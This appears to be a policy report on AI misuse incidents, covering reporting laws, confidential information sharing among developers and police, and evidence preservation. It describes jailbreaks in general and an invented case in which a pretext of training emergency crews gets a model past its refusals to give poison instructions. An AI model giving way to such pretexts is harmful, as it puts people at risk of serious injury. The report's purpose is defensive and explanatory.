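European law is no clearer. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to apply, but the AI Act exempts the testing and development of models before release, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so it is arguable whether it covers a test that reached the open internet.

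Of the three states' laws, only California's was in force in July. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report there, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then sued the company on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

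### What a first report can contain

California asks developers to report the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved their internal use of a model. New York and Illinois ask for the same information.

Soon after a suspected attack, a developer can usually say which model and account were involved, what the user asked, how the safeguards responded and what it has shut off. It may not know whether the attacker followed the model's advice, whether another company's model also helped or how many people were harmed. An early statement about the cause can also mislead, as when officials in The Dalles blamed restaurant workers for the salmonella outbreak.

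The states make reporting harder by asking developers why the incident qualifies. The answer may depend on whether the model materially contributed to the harm, which is often not yet known, so companies may wait to report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, and a company that is still unsure about its model's role can argue that it has not discovered one. New York and Illinois mostly close this gap by starting the clock at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

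The EU's Code has developers report in stages, so they can immediately send what they know and explain the cause later. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, the company must send a first report within the deadline, updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Across these reports, the company must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective steps and the root cause.

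The states do not require follow-up reports. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so a state could receive one paragraph and never learn the cause. New York's office could use its rule-making power to require follow-up, since the RAISE Act specifically mentions further requirements for information after an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while a company is containing the problem, then a full report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. The full report would cover how and when the company detected the incident, whether it had seen similar ones before, how quickly it told those affected, and whether any harm continues.

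A company will be more candid early on if a mistaken first report cannot easily be used against it. Under the EU's Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state laws have no equivalent clause, but they do not penalise a developer for false statements about catastrophic risk made reasonably and in good faith.

### The argument over narrow definitions

Developers have practical reasons to want narrow definitions. A vague duty would lead cautious lawyers to report everything, and the volume could overwhelm regulators, as child abuse reports have overwhelmed the police. Writing reports also takes time from the staff containing the incident, and each report may become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that has to report more also has less reason to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader duties, acknowledge that if a duty applied only to problems found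 in a risk assessment, companies would have an incentive to do fewer or weaker assessments.

A numerical threshold is also easy to apply. Gomez and colleagues criticise the American threshold as too high, but they say it gives a clear trigger, whereas a developer cannot easily turn "infringement" of fundamental rights law into something to look for in its data.

California's legislators restricted certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

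One argument against narrow definitions is that reports would come too late. Governments need to hear about the failures that come before a disaster because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they don't need a report to learn that 50 people have died. Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent in public health, where international rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. They also argue that a developer is badly placed to judge whether an incident has caused harm, because it can see its model helping with a weapon but the deaths occur outside its systems.

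Narrow definitions also miss harm that builds up over many incidents. The state threshold applies to a single incident, so if 60 users got past the same safeguard and each poisoned one person, the law would treat them as 60 small events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, though no single image would count as a disaster. EU rules address a similar problem by requiring banks to add together computer failures that have the same root cause.

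For ongoing harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental illness, Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators set a normal rate of harm and require a report when the rate rises sharply. They admit that nobody yet has the agreed categories or continuous data to do this.

The paper's evidence is useful but limited. It tests its own criteria on only ten incidents, which other assessors might judge differently, and its criticism of the laws is based mostly on reading their texts. It also applies the wrong part of California's law when it says that theft of model weights counts as a reportable incident if it causes property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions. The definition for reporting requires death or bodily injury, so it is even narrower than the paper suggests.

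Much of the disagreement disappears if the burden of a report depends on how serious the event is. Arnold and Llerena argue that a short notice can cover a wide range of events, while narrow definitions apply only to more demanding disclosures. This seems right, since California requires little more than a date and a paragraph. For misuse, the most important additions would be confirmed cases of expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon and thefts of a powerful model's weights, both reportable even if nobody has been hurt. Developers can observe both directly, and such events should be rare enough not to overwhelm anyone.

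### Whether the reports reach the police

Developers could report directly to police under the 24-hour rule, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. A user's imminent attack on a school does not meet that definition, so the deadline does not apply. The rule would cover an engineered disease that was still spreading, or a model that was still attacking hospital computers.

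California's SB 53 does not require a developer to call the police. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft required the developer to tell the appropriate law enforcement authority. The enacted version lets it tell any suitable authority, including a public safety agency. For a spreading disease, that could be the health department, and the police would then depend on health officials to inform them.

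Ordinary reports go to civilian offices, which have discretion over whether to forward them. California's Office of Emergency Services or its attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, so a report could reach the FBI or the state police, but the list does not mention local or foreign police. New York's office may share reports with any other government body and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The route is shortest in Illinois, where the attorney general receives every report at the same time as the emergency agency.

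In the EU, these reports go to the AI Office and national regulators, which are not police forces. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows confidential exchanges with countries outside the EU under agreed terms, but they are referring more to regulators and national security officials than to police.

Chinese rules come closest to requiring developers to report misuse itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to report any misuse by users to the relevant authorities. The measures also require models to uphold "core socialist values", so the reported misuse may well include political speech.

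## Sharing information while keeping it confidential

After a developer calls the police or reports to a regulator, it will get requests for more information. Detectives will want the user's conversations, a safety institute will want to know what the model revealed, and rival developers will want to know how the user got past the safeguards. Nearly all of this is confidential, and who may receive it depends on why it is confidential.

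### Five kinds of secret

The table gives the position in the United States, where most of the large Western developers are based.

| What needs protecting | Who may receive it | Main rule | Harm if it leaks | Harm if nobody shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' private conversations | Police, with legal process or in an emergency | Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, and the company's privacy promises | Exposes people who may have done nothing wrong | Police miss an attack or an accomplice |
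| Trade secrets, such as how a safeguard works | Anyone the developer chooses | Contracts, and a federal law that punishes officials who disclose them | Rivals copy the work and attackers study it | Officials cannot judge whether a repair is adequate |
| Dangerous technical content | Specialists who need it to assess or block it | Few general rules outside nuclear weapons | Gives the next attacker a method | Other models keep the same weakness |
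| Facts of a live police case | Investigators and the people they decide to tell | Grand jury secrecy, court orders, police policy | The suspect flees or destroys evidence | Possible victims and other companies cannot protect themselves |
| Classified intelligence | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Presidential order on classification | Exposes a spy or a method of spying | The developer cannot recognise the attacker in its own logs |

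Outside an emergency, the US Stored Communications Act generally bars a company from volunteering a user's account records to the government, but lets it give them to anyone else. If the Act covers chatbots, a developer could more easily tell a rival which email address it had banned than tell the police. Privacy law elsewhere, particularly in Europe, may still forbid telling the rival.

Unlike other confidential information, dangerous technical content is no safer to share once names are removed. A working method for making a pathogen is dangerous even when sent only to colleagues, because one of them may be careless with it. Most people in an investigation can do their jobs without such details. An officer about to search a house, for example, needs to know that the suspect may have a poison and how to avoid exposure, but not how to make the poison.

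Secrecy during a police investigation can prevent developers from fixing a safeguard. Many federal cases go before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. Prosecutors may share grand jury material with other government staff who are helping them enforce criminal law, but those staff may use it only for that purpose, with exceptions mainly for terrorism and attacks by foreign powers. Outside those exceptions, if a scientist at the American safety institute learned from grand jury material how a suspect had got past a model's safeguards, the scientist could not use that knowledge to warn other developers. A grand jury's request for copies of a developer's logs does not make the logs themselves secret, so the developer can usually brief the institute directly unless a court has ordered it not to.

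Agencies often share part of a classified report by writing a second version that leaves out the source, so that people without a clearance may read it. In an emergency that threatens life, the head of an agency can also authorise disclosing classified information to someone without a clearance.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers already have one standing channel for sharing information with each other, a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

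Members may share three categories of information. The first is flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information about who might be responsible. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

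The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- developing safer models
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policy
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in the company's own systems

A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can train its own model to resist it, but cannot use the information to make a more competitive product.

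These limits also help with antitrust law, which competitors can break by exchanging information, for example to agree on prices or hold back products. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining a narrow scope and legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time it tested information sharing by alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

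After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had strengthened their systems as a result. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The document gives no counts or detailed examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their embarrassing failures or mostly things they would have published anyway.

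The agreement suits some kinds of misuse better than others. Members can warn each other about a jailbreak that someone used to get weapons advice, because it exploits a flaw. But a user who tells a chatbot that he plans to shoot his classmates has not attacked the model or revealed a new capability. If the company bans him, none of the three categories clearly covers a warning to the rival company whose chatbot he uses next.

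The agreement also has no full channel to governments. Individual members can brief an agency, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments as a group. Its stated next step was a trial with other AI companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share security vulnerabilities found by AI. Because that group deals with software flaws, it would not be the place to report a dangerous user.

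### Labels, patterns and cleared contacts

The FBI and CDC procedure has only two markings, one for each side's sensitive material. Cybersecurity teams use a finer system called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), whose labels show how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The right-hand column below lists suggested ways for a developer to use each label after an AI misuse incident.

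| Label | Who may see it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The dangerous instructions a model produced |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A detailed account of a jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | Warning signs for businesses that build on the model |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | A general description of the technique |
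| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public safety notice |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. They cannot block a subpoena, and an agency that receives a document marked TLP:RED may still have to release it under a public records law unless an exemption applies. They also restrict only who may read a document. A recipient who respects the label could still use the document to write a sales pitch, so the Forum's list of permitted uses is also needed.

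People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and schools, so a conversation may identify its author to someone from the same town even after the developer removes the name. Developers can sometimes describe a pattern of misuse instead of sharing conversations, for example that users are splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and spreading them over several accounts. But other developers then have no real examples to test against, and may build a filter that misses the misuse or blocks chemistry students' legitimate questions.

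To find out whether a banned user has moved to another service, a company could give its rivals a hash of the user's email address, which is a short digital fingerprint computed from the address. Each rival would hash its own users' addresses in the same way and look for a match, so no company would have to send a list of addresses. This gives only modest privacy protection, because anyone with a large collection of addresses can hash them all and find the match. The user can also defeat the check by registering with a new address.

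Normally, only people with security clearances can receive classified information, as some health officials found during the anthrax attacks. A developer should therefore have a few safety staff cleared in advance. Those staff may learn that a foreign state controls certain accounts but be unable to tell colleagues why the company should close them.

Companies' contracts can also impose too much secrecy. Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that Anthropic's confidentiality agreement stopped organisations from warning others about urgent security flaws, and asked the company to drop those terms. Anthropic changed them, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Developers should include an exception for urgent warnings in their agreements with incident partners from the start.

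### Legal protection for those who share

The broadest American protection for sharing information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. On 8 December 2026 the Act was still in force, and the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Unless Congress acted, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. Its status may have changed since, so anyone planning to rely on it will need to check.

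The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them, with each other and with the government. In return, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, they receive protections concerning liability, public disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of what they share. The American Public Power Association says the Act also offers limited antitrust protection. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

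The original Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions and let it lapse several times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that companies could not easily tell whether they could rely on it. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. The Trump administration also wants a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term version include a provision on speech, and that this had produced a stalemate by October. The White House is pressing regulators to encourage voluntary sharing because it worries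 that it knows too little about growing threats (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026).

Even if Congress renewed it permanently, the Act would cover only part of AI misuse, because it concerns threats to computer systems. A developer can probably rely on it to share information about criminals using its model to attack hospital networks, but not about a user planning a poisoning. Jailbreaks are a less clear case, because a jailbreak defeats a control on the model but may leave the company's systems secure. For violent misuse, the developer can rely only on the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act.

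State laws give some protection to the reports that developers file. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires officials to consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before sending a report to other parts of government. From 2027 the state must also publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the companies' information. These protections do not stop a victim's lawyers from demanding the developer's own records in a lawsuit, which many companies will fear more than a journalist's public records request.

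### One incident in three versions

Suppose that a developer finds that a user has got past its model's refusals by claiming to train emergency crews. The model gave him instructions for making a poison, and he then wrote that he would use it at his former workplace next week. The case is invented, as are the three notices that follow. The police would need something like this:

> A user has told our chatbot that he will poison staff at the warehouse named below, probably on Tuesday. He says he lost his job there in January. We enclose his account details, recent connection records and the messages about the threat. Our model gave him instructions that our specialists think could work, so treat anything you find as dangerous. We have kept the full record and have not yet closed the account. The person named below will answer at any hour.

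The safety institute's version leaves out the man and the warehouse, and concentrates on the model:

> This model stopped refusing questions about a toxic substance when the user claimed to train emergency crews. We have reproduced the failure with our own prompts and enclose the results, marked TLP:RED. Please tell us whether the instructions in them would work and how much they add to published sources. The police are investigating a related case, so please do not discuss this with other companies until we confirm that you can.

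The version for rivals contains neither the person nor the poison:

> Some models may stop refusing questions about toxic substances once a user claims to train emergency crews. Please check whether yours do, and look for this approach in your logs. We have seen it succeed at least once. This message is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

The second notice relies on reproduced answers for a legal reason. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it restricts sharing a user's messages with the American safety institute, which is a government body, even if his name is removed. By repeating the trick with its own prompts, the developer can show what the model does without handing over anything the user wrote. The institute does not see the user's exact wording, which might matter if the failure depends on it.

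The third notice also has a drawback. Rival developers can use it to repair their models but cannot tell from it whether the suspect also has an account with them, so the police would have to ask each company separately. Detectives might also want the developer to delay the notice, in case news of it reaches the suspect. That risk is small because the notice includes no name, place or substance, whereas every day of delay leaves other models open to the same trick. The developer should tell the police that it intends to send the notice and give them a few hours to object.

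### Telling the government first

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a research finding, not misuse, so there was no suspect or victim, but the companies still had to decide whom to tell first and how much to say.

The AI companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. On 2 December, before the companies' own statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most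 sensitive networks to move to newer encryption faster, without explaining how an attack would work. The companies added that the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards.

Neither announcement identified the affected algorithms, and people with partial knowledge began to guess. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the two main families of encryption on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, used the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance to infer a likely candidate. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, collected these reactions and argued that silence was causing panic and might lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and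 to make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA.

There is a strong case for withholding the attack methods, because they are what an attacker lacks. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, because operators have to know what to replace, and guidance on that gives experts a good idea of which algorithms are affected. A developer reporting a jailbreak has a similar choice and can usually name the affected models without revealing the prompt.

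Telling a government first also gives it influence over what happens next. On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research, and that the NSA had proposed security clearances for such work and a "first look" at findings (summarised in Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The possible rules also include limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so it is unclear how voluntary the pause was. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, and it could benefit if a weakness stayed secret. Before choosing which agency to tell, a developer should consider what other uses that agency might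 have for the information.

### Proposals for a central coordinator

A single body that received reports and passed them to the right people would spare developers some of these choices. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearing house, adapted from an earlier Federation of American Scientists design. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would use a standard form to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar findings. The coordinator would rank reports by severity and send them to one of four groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree its first steps in advance. Group members from the reporting company would have to stand aside, and the form would not require trade secrets.

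Mehta designed the system for AI that companies use internally and leaves publicly sold products to a later phase, so it would not cover misuse by customers at first. The police are not among the four groups. Mehta suggests CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) and the Commerce Department's export control bureau as possible US hosts, but neither has authority to require incident reports.

There is no obvious alternative host either. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes an August proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. The White House then set up an AI task force without CISA, and experts worried that the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body without government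 oversight, but it would set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The best argument for a coordinator is that a careful attacker could ask three companies' models for different parts of a plan. Each developer would see a fairly innocent question, and only somebody with information from all three could connect them. But to know that the three accounts belonged to one person, the coordinator would have to hold information that identifies users, most of whom would be harmless. Hackers would want these files, police might prefer searching them to asking a court for one user's records, and some governments would use them to find critics.

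Shared information can also hurt companies. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned Trump administration officials that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model were flawed. Amazon belongs to the Forum, as Anthropic does, and sells its own AI models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government took the concern to Anthropic, which thought it minor, and the dispute ended with Anthropic shutting off access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Access later returned, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) blames personality clashes and poor communication for the escalation. A coordinator with its own testers could have checked the claim before officials acted on it, but it could equally have given a competitor an official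 place to complain.

American aviation has partly solved this problem by separating the agency that collects reports from the regulator. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which removes identities before anyone else sees the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use them to punish people. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI incident reporting could be divided in a similar way, with a coordinator collecting failed safeguards and bypass methods under legal protection while developers sent named suspects straight to the police. The coordinator would then miss an attacker who split a plan among three companies, unless the companies also compared hashed account details. The law should protect the notice itself but leave the company's underlying logs open to courts, or a developer could keep evidence of a failure out of court by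 reporting it. Congress would have to write that protection, and since September 2025 it has renewed the 2015 Act only for periods of less than a year.

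## Preserving evidence and the chain of custody

A conversation that a developer sends to the police may be used to convince a jury two years later. By then the company may have retired the model and rebuilt its safety filters, and the employee who exported the file may have left. Defence lawyers will ask whether the user typed those words, whether the model gave those answers, and who could have changed the file since. The police and the developer can answer only if they kept the right records from the start, along with a written history of everyone who handled them, known as the chain of custody.

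### What an AI incident leaves behind

| Record | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, uploaded files and outputs | What the user wanted and what help the model gave | The user deletes the chat, or the company's deletion date arrives |
| Account, connection and payment data | Who used the account, when and from where | Connection logs expire, or the company closes the account and erases it |
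| Safety-filter scores | Whether the software noticed the danger | The company replaces the filter and discards the old scores |
| Reviewers' notes and staff messages | What the company knew and why it acted or did nothing | Office chat systems delete old messages |
| Actions by AI agents, such as commands, web visits and purchases | What the AI did beyond answering questions | The temporary computer that the agent used wipes itself |
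| Model version, hidden instructions and settings | Which product the user was really dealing with | An update replaces them |

Companies delete most conversations automatically. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic's terms that year let it keep prompts and answers that its filters had flagged for up to two years, and the filters' scores for up to seven. A detective who requested records after three years might get the scores but not the conversation.

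Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their conversations, so police have to ask the customer, who may have kept a copy. If a company has built its own app on a developer's model, police need to contact both companies, because the developer may hold the messages but know the user only by a number, while the app's owner has the user's name and credit card details.

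An AI agent that breaks into a network leaves records on several companies' computers, whose clocks may differ by minutes. It often works on a temporary machine that is deleted when the task ends. At NIST's May workshop, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged".

Developers change the model behind a product name without users noticing. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That helps, but the weights alone do not recreate the service, because the user's experience also depended on the hidden instructions, filters and search tools running at the time.

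A ban can destroy evidence if closing the account starts the ordinary deletion process, so the developer should suspend deletion before banning the user. If the user ran a downloaded model, investigators should copy both the model file and the chat history from the device. Comparing the file's hash with that of the published version can show whether the user ran that version or an altered one.

### From the company's servers to the police

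The procedure below applies ordinary digital forensics to a chatbot's records.

1. Freeze. A named employee suspends deletion for the account, any linked accounts, the filter scores and staff messages about the case. The employee also saves the model version, instructions and settings that were in use.
2. Copy. The employee exports whole conversations in the system's own format, with all times in one time zone, and notes the exact search used and the number of messages it found. Screenshots are a poor substitute because they leave out technical data and are easy to fake.
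3. Hash. A program such as SHA-256 turns each file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string.
4. Log. Everyone who touches the file writes down the time, the action and the reason when they do it, not a week later.
5. Transfer. The company sends the file encrypted, and the recipient hashes it again and confirms that the two strings match.
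6. Store. The police keep the original where nobody can change it and work on copies. The storage system records who opens it.
7. Produce in court. A witness or a signed certificate explains how the company makes and keeps such records, and a final hash shows that the exhibit is the file that the company exported.

Here is an invented custody record for the warehouse case in the previous section, in which a user told a chatbot that he would poison his former colleagues. The developer has already sent his threats to the police as an emergency, and this record covers the rest of his conversations. A real record would give names instead of job titles.

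| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Hash (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:05 | Security analyst | Suspended deletion for the account and two linked accounts | None |
| 3 March, 14:40 | Security analyst, company lawyer watching | Exported 212 messages as file A | 7c1e…09d4 |
| 3 March, 14:52 | Security analyst | Found that file A lacked two images. Kept it, and exported the messages and images as file B | e35a…b81f |
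| 3 March, 15:10 | Company lawyer | Sent the detective both hashes but neither file | Both as above |
| 4 March, 11:15 | Company lawyer | After receiving a warrant, sent files A and B through the police's encrypted portal | Both as above |
| 4 March, 11:32 | Detective | Hashed both files again. Both matched | Both as above |
| 4 March, 11:50 | Detective | Put both files in read-only storage and made a working copy of file B | Both as above |

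The analyst kept the faulty export and recorded the fault. If the analyst had deleted file A, a defence lawyer could reasonably have asked what was in it.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since somebody hashed it. The analyst could have altered the conversation beforehand, or searched badly and missed another linked account. The hashes disclosed nothing about the conversations, so the company could send them to the detective before the warrant arrived. Sending them early narrowed the opportunity for tampering, because from 15:10 on the first day the company could not change either file without the police noticing. Only a second person repeating the search would guard against missed records.

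### Preservation requests and warrants

In the United States, police can require a provider to preserve records without going to a judge. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, a provider must preserve the records it holds for 90 days after a government body asks, and for another 90 if the body renews the request. Police do not have to show grounds for suspicion or tell the user. The request covers only records the provider already has, so police who expect the suspect to keep using the service have to send further requests.

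Police who have made a preservation request still need legal process to read the records, and the kind of process required depends on the record.

| What police want | What they need | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, connection times, network address, payment details | Subpoena | Usually only that the records are relevant, without a judge's approval |
| Other account records, but no message contents | Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records matter to a current investigation |
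| Conversations | Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime |

The U.S. Code still lets police use a subpoena for some messages older than 180 days if they notify the user, but technology companies generally insist on a warrant. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's policy of releasing content only for a "valid warrant or equivalent" and reports that the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok.

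Filter scores and reviewers' notes are hard to place in the table. They are the company's own records about a user, which suggests that a court order is enough, but a note that quotes a threat contains part of the conversation and may require a warrant. A warrant that names the scores, the notes and the model version avoids this dispute and prompts the company to look for them.

The Act's uncertain application to chatbots also affects the preservation of evidence. One provision protects messages that a company holds solely to store or process for the customer, but not those it may read for other purposes. Developers read conversations to detect abuse, and many train models on them. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, police will lose the power to freeze conversations by letter. Federal law would still punish anyone who destroyed records to obstruct a federal investigation,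 but detectives would be wise to get a warrant or subpoena within days instead of relying on the 90-day freeze.

#### Starting from a prompt

Sometimes police have the text of a prompt but don't know who wrote it. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user whom it suspected of running a child abuse site. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* called this possibly the first such case. The suspect had pasted an excerpt from the chatbot into a conversation, according to Cybersecurity News. The warrant sought the user's other conversations, names, email addresses, connection logs and payment details.

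The constitutional limits on such searches are unsettled. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain Google's records of which phones were near a crime, but it left open whether the warrant in that case was valid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), it is unclear whether the ruling extends to "keyword warrants", which ask a search engine who looked up a particular address. Colorado's highest court accepted such a warrant as reasonable, while the main opinion in a Pennsylvania case found no privacy interest in ordinary internet searches.

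A warrant to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt would resemble a keyword warrant. It would be easier to defend if the prompt were long and distinctive, since a request for everyone who had asked about ricin would include students and crime writers.

### Records in another country

A Canadian or Brazilian detective usually needs records that an American company holds. The Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, lets the detective have them preserved quickly. Each member country must run a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, every day. The detective's contact point calls its American counterpart, which can have the data preserved for at least 60 days while the detective's government prepares a formal request for it.

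A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a formal request for evidence from another country. That is tolerable for a trial but too slow to stop an attack, so in an emergency police have to rely on the company to disclose the evidence voluntarily.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to preserve and hand over records under their control even if the servers are abroad, a rule found in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. The Act also allows agreements under which a foreign country's police can send orders for serious crimes directly to American companies, as long as the orders do not target Americans. The agreement with Britain has been in force since 2022 and the one with Australia since 2024. Canada announced talks on one in 2022.

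A company can ask a court to cancel or narrow an American warrant for a foreigner's messages if complying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. It normally has 14 days to do so, and it must preserve the records while the court decides.

Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let an authority in one member state order a provider represented in another to preserve data for 60 days, or to produce it within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so lawyers may dispute whether a chatbot qualifies. According to OpenAI's published policy for police (OpenAI, 2025), its Irish company will honour preservation requests that are valid under Irish and EU law.

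### Getting the records admitted

American federal courts set a low bar for authenticating a document. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering it needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. For a conversation log, an employee can describe how the system records messages. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, or that a copy's hash matches the original. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object. A gap in the chain of custody usually gives the jury a reason to doubt the evidence but does not keep it out.

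Even authentic records can fail to prove who wrote a message, or be excluded as hearsay. Prosecutors have to show that the suspect, and not a flatmate, was typing, and they can use payment records, network addresses and the suspect's own device to do so. They can generally use a user's messages against that user as the user's own statements. Courts have tended not to treat a machine's output as hearsay, because no person made the statement. But a reviewer's note is a person's statement, and a reviewer who wrote one to help the prosecution may have to testify.

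The federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. It could not take effect before December 2027.

Developers' logs can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. English courts presume a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The government began reviewing that presumption in 2025, after faulty accounting software contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran post offices.

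### What went wrong with the anthrax samples

The FBI mishandled an important sample in its search for the source of the 2001 anthrax letters, even though it had money, time and good scientists. In February 2002 it sent subpoenas to 16 American laboratories thought to hold the Ames strain, the type found in the letters. Each laboratory had to submit two samples of every stock, grown in a specified way. Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army institute at Fort Detrick, used homemade tubes of growth medium instead of the commercial ones the instructions called for. The FBI rejected his samples and discarded its copies.

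According to The New York Sun's *FBI Destroyed Unique Anthrax Strain*, Vahid Majidi, who ran the FBI's office for weapons of mass destruction, later said the bureau had destroyed the anthrax sample because it doubted a court would accept it. He conceded that "obviously we would do things differently today". A duplicate survived because the procedure was to send a second copy to Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University.

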